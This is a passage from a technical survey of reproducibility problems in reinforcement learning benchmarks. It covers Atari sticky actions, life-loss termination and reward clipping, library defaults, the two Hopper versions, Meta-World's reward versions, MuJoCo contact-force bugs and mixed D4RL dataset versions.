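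Their remedy was *sticky actions*. At every frame, with probability 0.25, the game ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the action it executed on the previous frame. This makes transitions random and adds the previous action to the state, because the next frame now depends on it.

The disturbance is small. A new action arrives exactly $k$ frames late with probability $0.25^k \times 0.75$, so the average delay is a third of a frame. With a frame skip of 4, a decision has no effect with probability $0.25^4$, or 1 in 256. These figures hold if the random draw happens on each frame, inside the frame skip. If a user put a sticky-action wrapper outside the frame-skip wrapper, one draw would apply to all four frames and one decision in four would have no effect. Users of either setup could report "sticky actions 0.25, frame skip 4".

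Machado and colleagues ran the Brute, DQN and Sarsa(λ) with and without sticky actions for 50 million frames and averaged the scores from the last 100 training episodes. Sarsa(λ) is an older method that estimates values as a weighted sum of hand-designed image features.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ) | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
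| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

In Space Invaders, the Brute ranks first and DQN last when the game is deterministic, but sticky actions completely reverse the ranking. The result is unusually easy to interpret because only one number in the configuration changed and the Brute's design explains why it did so much worse.

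Machado and colleagues wanted a setting that would not hurt algorithms unless they exploited determinism, and they conclude that only the Brute suffered substantially. This seems right for DQN, whose largest drop was 11%, but it is less clear for Sarsa(λ), which lost 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders.

"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" rejects several alternatives to sticky actions for adding randomness. No-op starts leave the game deterministic once play begins, so the Brute, an algorithm that exploits determinism, still does well. They also have no effect in Freeway. Replacing some actions with random ones can make a careful player fall off a ledge in games such as Q*bert. The original Gym made each action last a random number of frames, which stops the agent from reacting during that time and makes the effective discount random.

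In *Dopamine*, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison with and without sticky actions, using five runs each of DQN and Rainbow. Sticky actions usually lowered the scores, although Rainbow's score in Space Invaders seemed to improve. Rainbow scored higher than DQN in both settings. Sticky actions seem able to change the ranking when one algorithm relies on memorisation, but otherwise they seem to affect mostly the scores.

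Sticky actions became one part of a wider protocol. Machado and colleagues also recommended that researchers:

- end episodes only when the game is over;
- count skipped frames when they report the amount of training;
- choose an algorithm's tuning parameters on a few games and test it on the others;
- report the average of the most recent training episodes at several points (they used the last 100 episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames), not the score of the best policy found along the way.

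Researchers follow this protocol in part. Clark and colleagues adopted its environment settings for their agent, Beyond The Rainbow, but their headline score uses the best single evaluation of each game during training, which they call standard practice. Machado and colleagues had advised against this because it hides instability and biases scores upwards. Two papers that cite the protocol can therefore report different quantities.

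### Ending an episode when a life is lost

Many Atari games give the player several lives. The ALE ends an episode when the game is over, but the DQN researchers ended each training episode when the agent lost a life and still tested it on whole games. Castro classes this as a change to the environment's dynamics. Because the learning target includes no rewards after a termination, the agent learns to avoid losing lives even though the game deducts no points for it.

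Treating the loss of a life as the end of an episode during training can help a great deal. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) reports that in Seaquest, a learner trained this way did significantly better throughout training than one trained on whole games. The paper calls the rule essential for matching DQN's published performance, although the original DQN paper hardly discussed it. The 2017 paper also says it is difficult to imagine a situation in which losing a life would be the best policy.

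Suppose an agent with a spare life is trapped in a corner where it can't score any more points, and a new life would bring another 400. If episodes last the whole game, the agent should give up the life. If losing a life ends the episode, the agent gets no more points whether it dies or waits, so it has no reason to give up the life. Ending episodes when a life is lost is therefore a task setting, not just a training aid. Castro, Moitra and colleagues found that it raised scores in some of the simpler games, and they cite earlier work by Bellemare and others in which it hindered performance in other games.

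How much the rule matters also depends on the algorithm. In the Dopamine experiments, which again used five runs, the rule could change reported performance dramatically, but it affected DQN less than the newer agent tested alongside it. In Castro's later experiment, however, the rule could have a large effect on DQN.

A variant of the rule lets the game continue after a lost life but records the loss as the end of an episode in the agent's stored experience. Clark and colleagues trained their agent with and without this "life information", using three seeds for the version with it. They concluded that results with it cannot validly be compared with results without it.

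Even the plain `terminal_on_life_loss` option works differently in different libraries. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* documentation page, calling `reset` after a lost life takes one empty step and continues the same game, which restarts only when all the lives are gone. In Gymnasium's wrapper, `reset` always restarts the game. In Breakout, for example, the player knocks out bricks with a ball. With the option on in Stable-Baselines3, the second episode begins with the bricks left over from the first life, so the agent's own play determines where it starts. In Gymnasium, every episode begins with a full wall, and the agent trains only on first lives. If both agents are then tested on whole games, the Gymnasium agent will have had no practice in continuing after a lost life.

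### Reward clipping

Atari games award points on very different scales. In Pong each reward is −1, 0 or 1, while a single event in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth over a thousand points. Larger rewards produce larger updates to the neural network, so one learning rate can't suit all the games. The DQN researchers therefore clipped every reward to between −1 and 1.

Clipping alters the reward function. If every non-zero reward is larger than 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores instead of how much (*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost is worth between 200 and 1,600 (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018, *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets*). Clipping reduces the value of the most valuable ghost from 160 pellets to one.

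Removing the clipping brings back the problem of scale. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) proposed Pop-Art to deal with it. Pop-Art keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its learning targets and trains the network on normalised targets, $(Y-\mu)/\sigma$. It then multiplies the network's output by $\sigma$ and adds $\mu$ to get a prediction in real points.

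There is a catch, because each update of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ would alter every prediction the network makes, including the good ones. Pop-Art avoids this by correcting the last layer at the same moment. If that layer computes $Wh+b$ from the features $h$, the new weights are

$$W_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}W, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}.$$

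Suppose the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 10 and the network outputs 5, so it predicts 50 points. If the standard deviation rises to 100, the correction lowers the output to 0.5 and the prediction is still 50.

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on 57 games with reward clipping, with Pop-Art in its place, and with neither. They compared the median update size for each game. For 95% of the games, these medians spanned almost four orders of magnitude with clipping, fewer than two with Pop-Art, and more than six with neither.

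The agents' behaviour changed too. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent did not favour ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot down the mothership quickly, which brings many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, but scored higher.

The agent trained on the real points scored fewer of them. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which gives little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away for both agents. Clark and colleagues later chose 0.997 for a related reason, arguing that a lower discount factor changes which policy is optimal for a strong agent. The effect of one setting can therefore depend on another that the experiment holds fixed.

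The Pop-Art version did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in normalised score was +0.4% and the mean difference was +34%. Scores rose dramatically in Centipede and Gopher and fell substantially in Video Pinball and Star Gunner, so clipping can have a large effect on individual games even though the median difference is small.

This comparison changed the reward and the algorithm together. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) separates their effects better because it tests two algorithms with and without reward clipping. Each algorithm trained a single agent to play all 57 games, and the scores are medians on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. IMPALA scored about 60% with clipping and close to 0% without it, while IMPALA with PopArt scored 110% and 101%. The effect of clipping therefore depends on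 the algorithm: removing it lowered IMPALA's score by about 60 points without PopArt and by nine points with it. As a result, the measured advantage of PopArt is about twice as large on unclipped rewards.

Clipping is no longer the only common choice. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that in 2018 Pohlen and colleagues significantly outperformed Pop-Art by training on values passed through a function that compresses large numbers, and that later large-scale agents, including Agent57, adopted the technique.

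Atari researchers compare agents trained on different reward functions. This seems acceptable as long as they test every agent on the game's own points, since reward clipping is then a training choice that belongs to the algorithm, like the discount factor. Sticky actions, however, change the game in which the agent earns those points.

### Defaults in different libraries

Users who accept every default still get different configurations from different libraries. The table draws on Castro's survey of defaults, with the entries for Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3 checked against those libraries' own pages. CleanRL uses Stable-Baselines3's wrappers.

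| Setting | Gymnasium | Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL | Dopamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost life ends the episode | No | Yes | No |
| Rewards clipped | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sticky actions | 0.25, set in the ALE | None added by the wrapper | Yes |
| Presses fire after a reset | No | Yes | No |
| Frame skip | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum no-ops at the start | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Castro lists reward clipping as on by default in Gymnasium, but Gymnasium's Atari wrapper has no clipping step, so users who want clipping have to add it. Frame stacking also requires a separate wrapper. EnvPool, a library that runs many environments in parallel, by default neither ends episodes when a life is lost nor clips rewards. The ALE ends any episode at 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play, a limit that also comes up in comparisons of algorithm code.

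Defaults in the ALE and in wrappers can also combine. Both apply a frame skip of 4 by default, so using them together without changing either setting would repeat each action 16 times. Gymnasium's wrapper stops with an error in this case, and Stable-Baselines3 warns users to apply its wrapper only to game versions without a built-in frame skip. Sticky actions can also stay on unnoticed, because a wrapper that doesn't add them doesn't turn them off in the ALE.

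Castro, Moitra and colleagues tested the effect of changing a whole set of defaults. They ran DQN and three of its successors, C51, Rainbow and IQN, first with each algorithm's published settings and then with Dopamine's common defaults, averaging five runs. In Space Invaders, the algorithms' relative performance was much the same under both. In Seaquest, C51 led by a wide margin under the published settings, with Rainbow ahead of IQN, but IQN led from early in training under the defaults.

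That result doesn't show that the environment caused the change. All four published configurations had no sticky actions and ended episodes when the agent lost a life, and Dopamine reverses both settings. Castro, Moitra and colleagues list no other differences for Rainbow. For C51 and IQN, Dopamine's defaults also change how fast random exploration decreases, how much experience the agent gathers before it starts learning, and how often it updates its target network. These are algorithm settings, and any of them might have helped IQN or hurt C51.

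### Two robots called Hopper

The same difficulty arises with simulated robots. Hopper is a one-legged figure that moves in two dimensions and has to hop forward without falling over. Researchers commonly use two versions, one from OpenAI's Gym and one from the DeepMind Control Suite, both of which run on the MuJoCo simulator. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) asked whether algorithms that succeed on one version also succeed on the other.

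The versions differ in at least three ways:

- **Body.** The Gym robot has four parts and three joints that the agent controls. The DeepMind robot's torso has an extra link and therefore a fourth joint.
- **Reward.** Gym adds a bonus for staying healthy (roughly, upright) to a bonus for forward speed and subtracts a small cost for large torques. DeepMind keeps each reward between 0 and 1, so an episode of 1,000 steps can return at most 1,000.
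- **Ending.** Gym terminates the episode when the robot topples. DeepMind lets it lie there, earning nothing, until a time limit truncates the episode at 1,000 steps.

The last difference affects the data an untrained agent collects. If the agent falls after 50 steps, Gym starts a new episode, while the DeepMind version continues the same one for another 950 steps, during which the agent will probably receive no reward. Voelcker and colleagues therefore describe the DeepMind reward as effectively sparser.

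Voelcker and colleagues trained three algorithms with 30 seeds each, far more than the Atari experiments used. SAC (soft actor-critic) learns directly from experience. MBPO and ALM build on SAC but also learn a model of how the environment behaves. All three algorithms came from papers that used the Gym version, and they kept the same tuning parameters across environments.

On the Gym version, SAC solved the task and the two model-based algorithms did as well or better. On the DeepMind version, SAC performed poorly and the model-based algorithms earned no reward. A researcher who tested only on Gym might therefore recommend learning a model, while one who used only DeepMind's version would recommend SAC. Voelcker and colleagues contrast this with ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark on which the ranking of methods held up when other researchers built a new test set.

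The Gym and DeepMind versions differ in the robot's body, the reward and the termination rule, so comparing them cannot show which differences are responsible for the results. Voelcker and colleagues therefore added a third version, the Gym robot with early termination switched off and nothing else changed. MBPO struggled there, but SAC and ALM earned about as much reward as before. Early termination matters for MBPO, but its absence alone does not explain why ALM fails on the DeepMind version.

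The remaining explanation could be the extra joint, the different reward or some combination. For example, removing early termination might do much more harm under DeepMind's reward than under Gym's. Finding out would require training on the intermediate versions, such as Gym's robot with DeepMind's reward or DeepMind's robot with early termination.

Tuning is another possible explanation, since the algorithms were developed on Gym and their parameters may have suited that version. Voelcker and colleagues tried moderate retuning of MBPO and ALM without success, which weakens this explanation but does not exclude it. They also point out that TD-MPC2, another model-based algorithm, does well on the DeepMind version, so the task is learnable and learning a model is not the obstacle. They did not run TD-MPC2 on Gym, because its code might have needed substantial changes to handle early termination.

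The last experiment concerned DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need"), which learns without any reward from the environment. The agent practises a set of numbered skills while a second network, the discriminator, predicts the current skill from the robot's states. The agent receives a higher reward when the discriminator can identify the skill. In the original paper, which used the Gym version, the robot learned a variety of dynamic movements. On the DeepMind version, it mostly folded itself into a distinct pose within 50 to 100 steps and stayed there.

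Voelcker and colleagues attribute the poses to the missing termination. This is plausible because a motionless pose is easy to recognise, and a robot that may lie on the ground for the whole episode can use poses that would have ended the episode in Gym. But they compared their own reimplementation on the DeepMind robot with the published results on the Gym robot, so the body and the code also differed. They do not report running DIAYN on the third version, which would have tested the explanation directly.

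They argue that the differences in observations and actions between the two versions of Hopper should not change the results this much. Researchers use Hopper as a stand-in for a wider class of control problems, so an algorithm that is good at that class ought to cope with both versions.

Finding out why ALM fails requires experiments that change one thing at a time, and for ALM only the third version comes close. But a reader can judge whether success on "Hopper" supports a claim about legged robots in general without knowing the cause. It is enough that the ranking reversed between two robots with the same name and nearly the same goal. This evidence covers only Hopper and a handful of algorithms, though, and other pairs of benchmarks may agree better.

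## Case reports of benchmarks that changed under the same name

The two Hoppers were separate programs from the start, but a single benchmark can also change over time while keeping its name, and sometimes even its version label. This happened to Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, and to the MuJoCo robots in Gym and Gymnasium. D4RL, a collection of recorded data, got new version labels, but researchers still compared scores across versions.

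### Meta-World's two sets of rewards

Meta-World consists of 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as closing a door, pushing a coffee mug, or picking up an object and placing it at a goal. At each step the agent chooses how far to move the hand in three dimensions and where to set the gripper's fingers. Researchers use the benchmark to study agents that learn many tasks at once. In MT10 and MT50, an agent trains and is tested on the same 10 or 50 tasks. Its score is the success rate, the percentage of test episodes in which it completes the task.

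Meta-World has had two sets of reward functions for training agents, V1 and V2. V1 adapts a reward function for picking up and placing an object to the other tasks, mostly by removing steps. In the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step when the agent succeeds. V2 gives between 0 and 10 per step in every task. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that V2 overwrote V1 at some point and that the benchmark's history contains numerous undocumented changes.

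The rewards in V1 and V2 differ by more than a constant factor, so the theorem about multiplying rewards by a constant does not apply. V1 led the arm through a fixed sequence of movements and recorded whether the gripper had already closed, so the reward depended on the past as well as the present state. On some tasks, an agent that maximised V1 would never reach a high success rate. The designers of V2 wrote a separate reward function for almost every task and adjusted these functions until PPO, a standard learning algorithm, could reach about 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. The choice between V1 and V2 is a task setting in the sense used for Deep Sea Treasure, because it can change which policy is best.

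Researchers could easily miss the change because they published success rates, which don't show what rewards an agent trained on. If they had published returns, those based on rewards of 1,200 would have looked out of place next to those based on rewards of 10.

To measure the consequences, McLean and colleagues trained several algorithms on both sets of rewards, with 10 seeds each, and summarised the results with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs. Three of the algorithms, Soft Modularization (SM), PaCo and MOORE, divide a neural network in different ways between what all the tasks share and what each task needs. The published figures below come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE. SM's published result used V1, while PaCo's and MOORE's used V2.

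| Task set and rewards | SM | PaCo | MOORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT10, published | 71.8 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| MT10, rerun on V1 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 61.4 |
| MT10, rerun on V2 | 84.9 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| MT50, published | 61.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
| MT50, rerun on V1 | 60.6 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
| MT50, rerun on V2 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 65.3 |

MOORE's apparent improvement over SM on the ten MT10 tasks came from the change in rewards. In the published figures, MOORE leads by 16.9 points. In the reruns, it leads by 83.2 to 71.4 when each method keeps its original rewards, V1 for SM and V2 for MOORE. When both train on V2 rewards, SM scores 84.9 and MOORE 83.2, a gap too small to show that SM is the better algorithm. When both train on V1 rewards, SM leads by ten points.

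The evidence for MT50 is less clear. MOORE's published lead of 11.9 points over SM disappears on V2, where SM scores 65.8 and MOORE 65.3, and McLean and colleagues describe the two as on par. But an appendix to their paper lists MOORE's V2 rerun on MT50 as 72.0. If that figure is right, MOORE still leads by about six points.

PaCo's published MT10 score also differs between sources. The MOORE paper lists it as 85.4, while the appendix to *Meta-World+* gives the figure from PaCo's own paper as 71.6. The rerun on V2 scored 73.6, which is closer to the lower figure. A reader of the MOORE paper would therefore have placed PaCo well ahead of SM, but with the same rewards PaCo is about 11 points behind.

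No single conversion factor can correct old scores, because the effect of the rewards depends on the algorithm. Moving from V1 to V2 on MT10 adds 13.5 points for SM, 21.8 for MOORE and 47.4 for PaCo. Tuning may explain part of these gains. McLean and colleagues took each algorithm's parameters from its own paper, so PaCo and MOORE ran on V1 with parameters that their designers had chosen for V2. Tuning can't explain all of the gains, since SM also did better on V2, with parameters chosen for V1.

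The more likely cause is the size of the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earned 1,200 on every step would have to learn values near 120,000, compared with 1,000 for an agent earning 10. V1 rewards also differ in scale from task to task, and a network that learns all the tasks together has to fit all these values at once. McLean and colleagues found that the value network's error was much lower on V2, and they connect this to the earlier PopArt results on playing many Atari games with one agent.

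The pattern was different in meta-learning, where the agent trains on 10 or 45 tasks and then has to adapt quickly to five new ones. McLean and colleagues tested two standard methods: MAML, which looks for starting parameters that a little further training can adapt to any task, and RL², which feeds the agent its own history of observations, actions and rewards. MAML did about equally well on V1 and V2, and RL² on V2 was statistically no different from MAML. RL² did much worse on V1, probably because the raw rewards are part of its input and V1's large values make the network hard to train. MAML therefore appears better than RL² with the V1 rewards but not with V2.

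McLean and colleagues could not reproduce the published scores for PCGrad, a method that adjusts the network's updates when two tasks pull in opposite directions. The published scores were 90 on MT10 and 70 on MT50, but they obtained 70.5 and 45.8 on V1, close to what another group had found in 2021. They suspect that the original scores came from an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available, in which case nobody can check them.

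The new release of Meta-World lets users choose the V1 or V2 rewards and adds no third set. Its task names now end in v3 (`reach-v3`, for instance) whichever rewards are used, so a paper has to state both the task name and the reward version. McLean and colleagues also blame copying baseline scores from earlier papers, and they advise researchers to run the baselines themselves.

### How a simulator update removed the contact forces

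Meta-World's own developers changed its rewards, while an update to the physics simulator caused the fault in Gym's Ant and Humanoid.

Ant is a four-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. In versions 2 and 3, its observation contained 111 numbers: 27 positions and velocities, and 84 contact forces, which describe how hard the ground and other objects push on each part of the body. The reward included a small penalty for large contact forces. Humanoid, a two-legged robot with arms, had similar observations and penalties.

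Gym read the forces from a field that MuJoCo originally filled in at every step. From version 2.0, MuJoCo filled it in only if the robot's model contained force sensors or the user called the responsible function directly. Evidently, neither condition was met for Ant and Humanoid, and Gym read zeros from the field. No error message appeared, and the environments kept their names.

In June 2019, Gym user pratikac (2019) reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that the last 84 numbers of the observation never changed. Another user in the thread traced the fault to a change listed in the MuJoCo 2.0 changelog. In November, a maintainer restored the requirement for the older simulator version, adding that the environments "don't really work with mujoco 2.0 anyway". Users could still override the requirement, and the problem persisted. In February 2022, *Contact forces are still zero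 in Ant-v2* (JamesKCS, 2022) reported that every contact force was zero over 10 million random steps with MuJoCo 2.1.0, while MuJoCo 1.5 produced nonzero forces.

How much did this matter? For Ant's reward, the formula on the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page allows an upper bound. The penalty is

$$0.0005 \times \lVert F \rVert^2,$$

where the environment first clips each force in $F$ to between −1 and 1. Six of the 84 numbers belong to the fixed world and are always zero, so at most 78 can contribute, and the penalty is at most 78 × 0.0005 = 0.039 per step. Over a full episode of 1,000 steps that makes 39 points, while merely staying healthy earns 1,000. The direct effect on Ant's score was therefore small. The effect on what the agent perceives was larger, since three quarters of its inputs went dead, and nothing in the formula tells us whether that makes learning harder or easier. One participant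 in the 2019 thread thought the task might be harder with less information. It could also be easier, because the network has fewer inputs to make sense of.

The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page is ambiguous about how the force penalty is limited. Its formula limits the squared force to 10 before multiplying it by a weight of 0.0000005, which would make the penalty negligible. Its list of options applies the limit of 10 to the penalty itself, which could then exceed the 5 points per step for staying healthy. Determining which is right requires checking the code.

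One participant in the 2019 thread argued that the fault did not invalidate published comparisons between methods as long as all the methods ran on the same MuJoCo version. Another was most worried about a case in which one paper finds algorithm X best under MuJoCo 1.5 and a later paper finds Y better than X under 2.0. If X is still better than Y under 1.5, the field would have replaced X with Y because of a simulator update. Nobody in the thread trained agents to check whether this had happened.

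### What versions 4 and 5 changed

The maintainers kept versions 2 and 3 for reproducing old results and made later changes under new labels. The table shows what users get if they keep the defaults.

| Environment version and simulator | Ant's observation | Ant's contact penalty | Humanoid's contact penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 or v3, MuJoCo before 2.0 | 111 numbers, 84 for contact forces | Active | Active |
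| v2 or v3, MuJoCo 2.0 or 2.1 | 111 numbers, 84 of them always zero | Always 0 | Always 0 |
| v4 | 27 numbers | Left out | Always 0 |
| v5 | 105 numbers, 78 for contact forces | Active | Active |

Version 4 moved the robots to a new programming interface for MuJoCo. For Ant, the maintainers fixed the contact forces but turned them off by default, so users had to set `use_contact_forces=True` to include them. The maintainers had run agents with and without the forces and believed that including them hurt performance. A bug report from December 2022, preserved as Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, pointed out that the option also turns on the contact penalty. The two sets of runs had therefore used different reward functions, and a lower return did not show that the agent walked any worse. A maintainer agreed that the justification had been wrong. The Hopper comparison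 had the same problem, but here it determined a default that many later users inherited.

The maintainers hoped at that point that a note in the documentation would let them avoid a version 5. They eventually released one with Gymnasium 1.0. It restored the forces and the penalty in Ant, and fixed a bug in version 4 of Humanoid that had kept the penalty at zero.

The Farama Foundation's announcement of version 5 lists other faults that had been present for years. Walker2d had a friction of 1.9 on its left foot and 0.9 on its right, and both feet now have 1.9. Several robots also received the reward for being healthy on every step, even when they were unhealthy. By default an episode ends when the robot becomes unhealthy, so this fault can add only one extra reward per episode, but the maintainers still found that agents learned faster without the fault.

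New labels make these changes visible to anyone who reports the label. Other changes took place under an existing label:

- **Humanoid-v2 and Humanoid-v3.** The robot's model changed slightly in Gym 0.21. The documentation warns that training results from before and after that release are not comparable, though both carry the same version label.
- **Pusher-v4.** In this task, an arm pushes an object to a target. A user in GitHub's *Problems with Collisions in Pusher-v4* tried several MuJoCo releases and found that collisions stopped working in 3.0.0, so that the arm could pass through the object it was supposed to push. MuJoCo's developers did not regard this as a bug in the simulator, which left Gymnasium's model of the arm and object as the thing to repair.
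- **Robots with capsule-shaped limbs.** MuJoCo's *Changelog* records that version 2.1.1 replaced an approximate formula for the inertia of capsules with an exact one. Models that rely on the automatic calculation have moved slightly differently ever since.

The Pusher thread also shows why maintainers hesitate to correct a fault. An alpha release of Gymnasium 1.0 already contained Pusher-v5 with the same problem. One maintainer first wanted to leave the fix to a version 6, because researchers might already have used version 5. He then accepted a fix to version 5, since the bug was critical and that version had appeared only in an alpha release. For Pusher-v4, the maintainers favoured blocking the environment on MuJoCo 3.0 and later. This protects users better than a warning because it prevents them from running a task that no longer matches its name.

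According to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page, the simulator's exact behaviour shifts slightly between releases even without such faults, because the order of arithmetic operations affects rounding. A paper that names "Ant-v2" or "Pusher-v4" therefore gives only part of the configuration. The reader also needs the MuJoCo version and, for Humanoid, the Gym version.

### D4RL, where the data and the test can come apart

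Version differences cause an additional problem in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded episodes. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known collection of such recordings, with data from human demonstrators, hand-written controllers and trained agents. Researchers train a policy on the recordings, then run it in the environment to measure its return. The result therefore depends on both the configuration that produced the data and the one used for the test.

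If the training and test environments differ, the policy faces a task it did not train for. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) warn that scores stop being comparable if the test uses a different simulator release, omits a wrapper or changes the time limit, and that nobody can detect the mismatch from the recorded numbers alone.

Suppose one researcher records data from Ant-v2 under MuJoCo 2.0 and another trains a neural network policy on it. The 84 contact forces are zero in every example, so the weights attached to them don't affect the output, and ordinary gradient training leaves those weights at their random starting values. If the second researcher tests the policy under MuJoCo 1.5, the contact forces are no longer always zero, and the random weights add noise to every action. The simulated ant may fall over even if the algorithm is sound and both environments are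 named Ant-v2.

D4RL scores also depend on reference values. Fu and colleagues put all tasks on a common scale with the formula

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where $R$ is the policy's average return, $R_{\min}$ is the return of a random policy and $R_{\max}$ is the return of an expert. A score of 100 means "as good as the expert", so its meaning changes if somebody substitutes a different expert.

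Younis and colleagues, from the Farama Foundation, regenerated the data for D4RL's navigation and manipulation tasks in 2026 because the original data depended on versions of Gym and mujoco-py that nobody maintains. They released the new data through Minari, a library that stores the environment's configuration together with the data. They followed the original procedures, but the new data is not bit-identical to the old because the simulator and the environments had changed.

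To check the new data, they trained six algorithms on it with three seeds each. IQL scored 87.7 on the smallest Ant Maze task, where an Ant walks to a goal, compared with a published 87.5 on the original data. On a door-opening task it scored 106.1, compared with 106.7. But AWAC and behaviour cloning (which imitates the recorded actions) scored higher on the new Ant Maze data than on the old, especially in the large mazes. Younis and colleagues attribute this to a different maze implementation and new recordings. As with Meta-World's rewards, the change helps some algorithms more than others, so mixing old and new scores could alter a ranking.

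The version labels add to the risk of confusion, because "Ant Maze v2" can now refer to either version 2 of the original D4RL Ant Maze data or the regenerated data, which is labelled `antmaze/umaze-v2` for the smallest maze.

Minari also contains a separate collection of MuJoCo data, which is new rather than a regeneration of D4RL's recordings. It includes HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, which are also in D4RL, but its experts are stronger, with returns 1.34 times as high as those of D4RL's experts on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times as high on Walker2d. If a random policy earns close to nothing, a policy that matches D4RL's expert and scores 100 there would score only about 75 on the new HalfCheetah scale and 67 on the new Walker2d scale. Younis and colleagues state that the two scales are not directly comparable, and a reader who overlooked this would think the policy had become worse.

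### Papers that mixed D4RL versions

Researchers had mixed versions of D4RL well before the regeneration. The original data for the MuJoCo robots exists in versions 0, 1 and 2. Decision Transformer, an influential algorithm from 2021, trained on version 2, but its authors compared it with published scores for an older algorithm, CQL, that came from version 0. Two 2022 papers document the mismatch. *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the results may not be comparable, and *Q-learning Decision Transformer* attributes some of the field's conflicting results to such mixing. Neither establishes how much of the difference between the two algorithms was due to the data, which would take a rerun like the one McLean and colleagues did for Meta-World.

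A second case involves Ant Maze. *Diffusion Policies creating a Trust Region for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduces an algorithm called DTQL, reports that another algorithm, SRPO, had been run on version 2 of the data and compared with rivals' scores on version 0. The SRPO paper did not mention the difference, which was visible only in the code. The DTQL team reran SRPO on version 0 and found that DTQL scored higher. This comparison uses the same data for both algorithms, but it may not be entirely fair to SRPO, because the team kept the parameters from SRPO's version 2 runs.

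Such cases are a poor basis for estimating how common the practice is. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* says that most papers use version 0, though this is "not always clearly stated", and *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) still finds that researchers sometimes copy results across versions. Neither gives a count. Known cases may understate the problem, because published tables don't reveal a mismatch and people found these cases only by reading the code, inspecting the observations or failing to reproduce a score. They may also overstate it, because users file bug reports about environments that changed and not about those that stayed the same.

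## Experiments that change the algorithm's code and keep the task

Two groups can run the same algorithm in the same environment with the same settings and get different scores because their code for the algorithm differs. Researchers measure this by keeping the environment the same and changing the algorithm's settings or implementation. Keeping the environment the same is difficult because every library has its own wrappers and defaults.

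### Early tests on simulated robots

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, tested TRPO and DDPG, which many robot-control papers used as baselines. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) limits how far each update can move the policy, and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) learns from stored experience. Islam and colleagues ran both algorithms on the Hopper and HalfCheetah tasks. HalfCheetah is a two-legged robot that earns reward for running. They changed one setting at a time, left the others at their defaults and averaged five runs.

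On HalfCheetah, a policy network with layers of 400 and 300 units clearly beat two smaller networks for both TRPO and DDPG. Some earlier papers had used a smaller network for their baselines. DDPG also did much better on the original rewards than on rewards multiplied by 0.1, although two earlier papers had reported 0.1 as the best scale. Such rescaling leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can only have affected learning. With the best settings, TRPO earned an average of 3,576 after 500 updates, compared with a published result of 1,914 for the same code and number of updates.

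Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, added two more algorithms, PPO and ACKTR, and also compared codebases. They ran five seeds per configuration for 2 million steps each, mostly with OpenAI's Baselines library. PPO did much worse with the larger network. On HalfCheetah, it scored 2,201 with two layers of 64 units and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300. Each update moved the larger network's policy about 34 times as far on average, so it probably needed a different learning rate or a tighter limit on updates. The ranking of algorithms also depended on the robot. Of the four algorithms, DDPG ranked first on HalfCheetah and last on Hopper, and TRPO did the reverse.

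Henderson and colleagues ran three DDPG codebases with the same settings. The table shows the average return on HalfCheetah for three sizes of policy network.

| DDPG code | 64, 64 | 400, 300 | 100, 50, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines | 4,198 | 5,579 | 5,600 |
| rllab++ | 2,771 | 2,845 | 1,638 |
| rllab | 1,573 | 850 | 1,224 |

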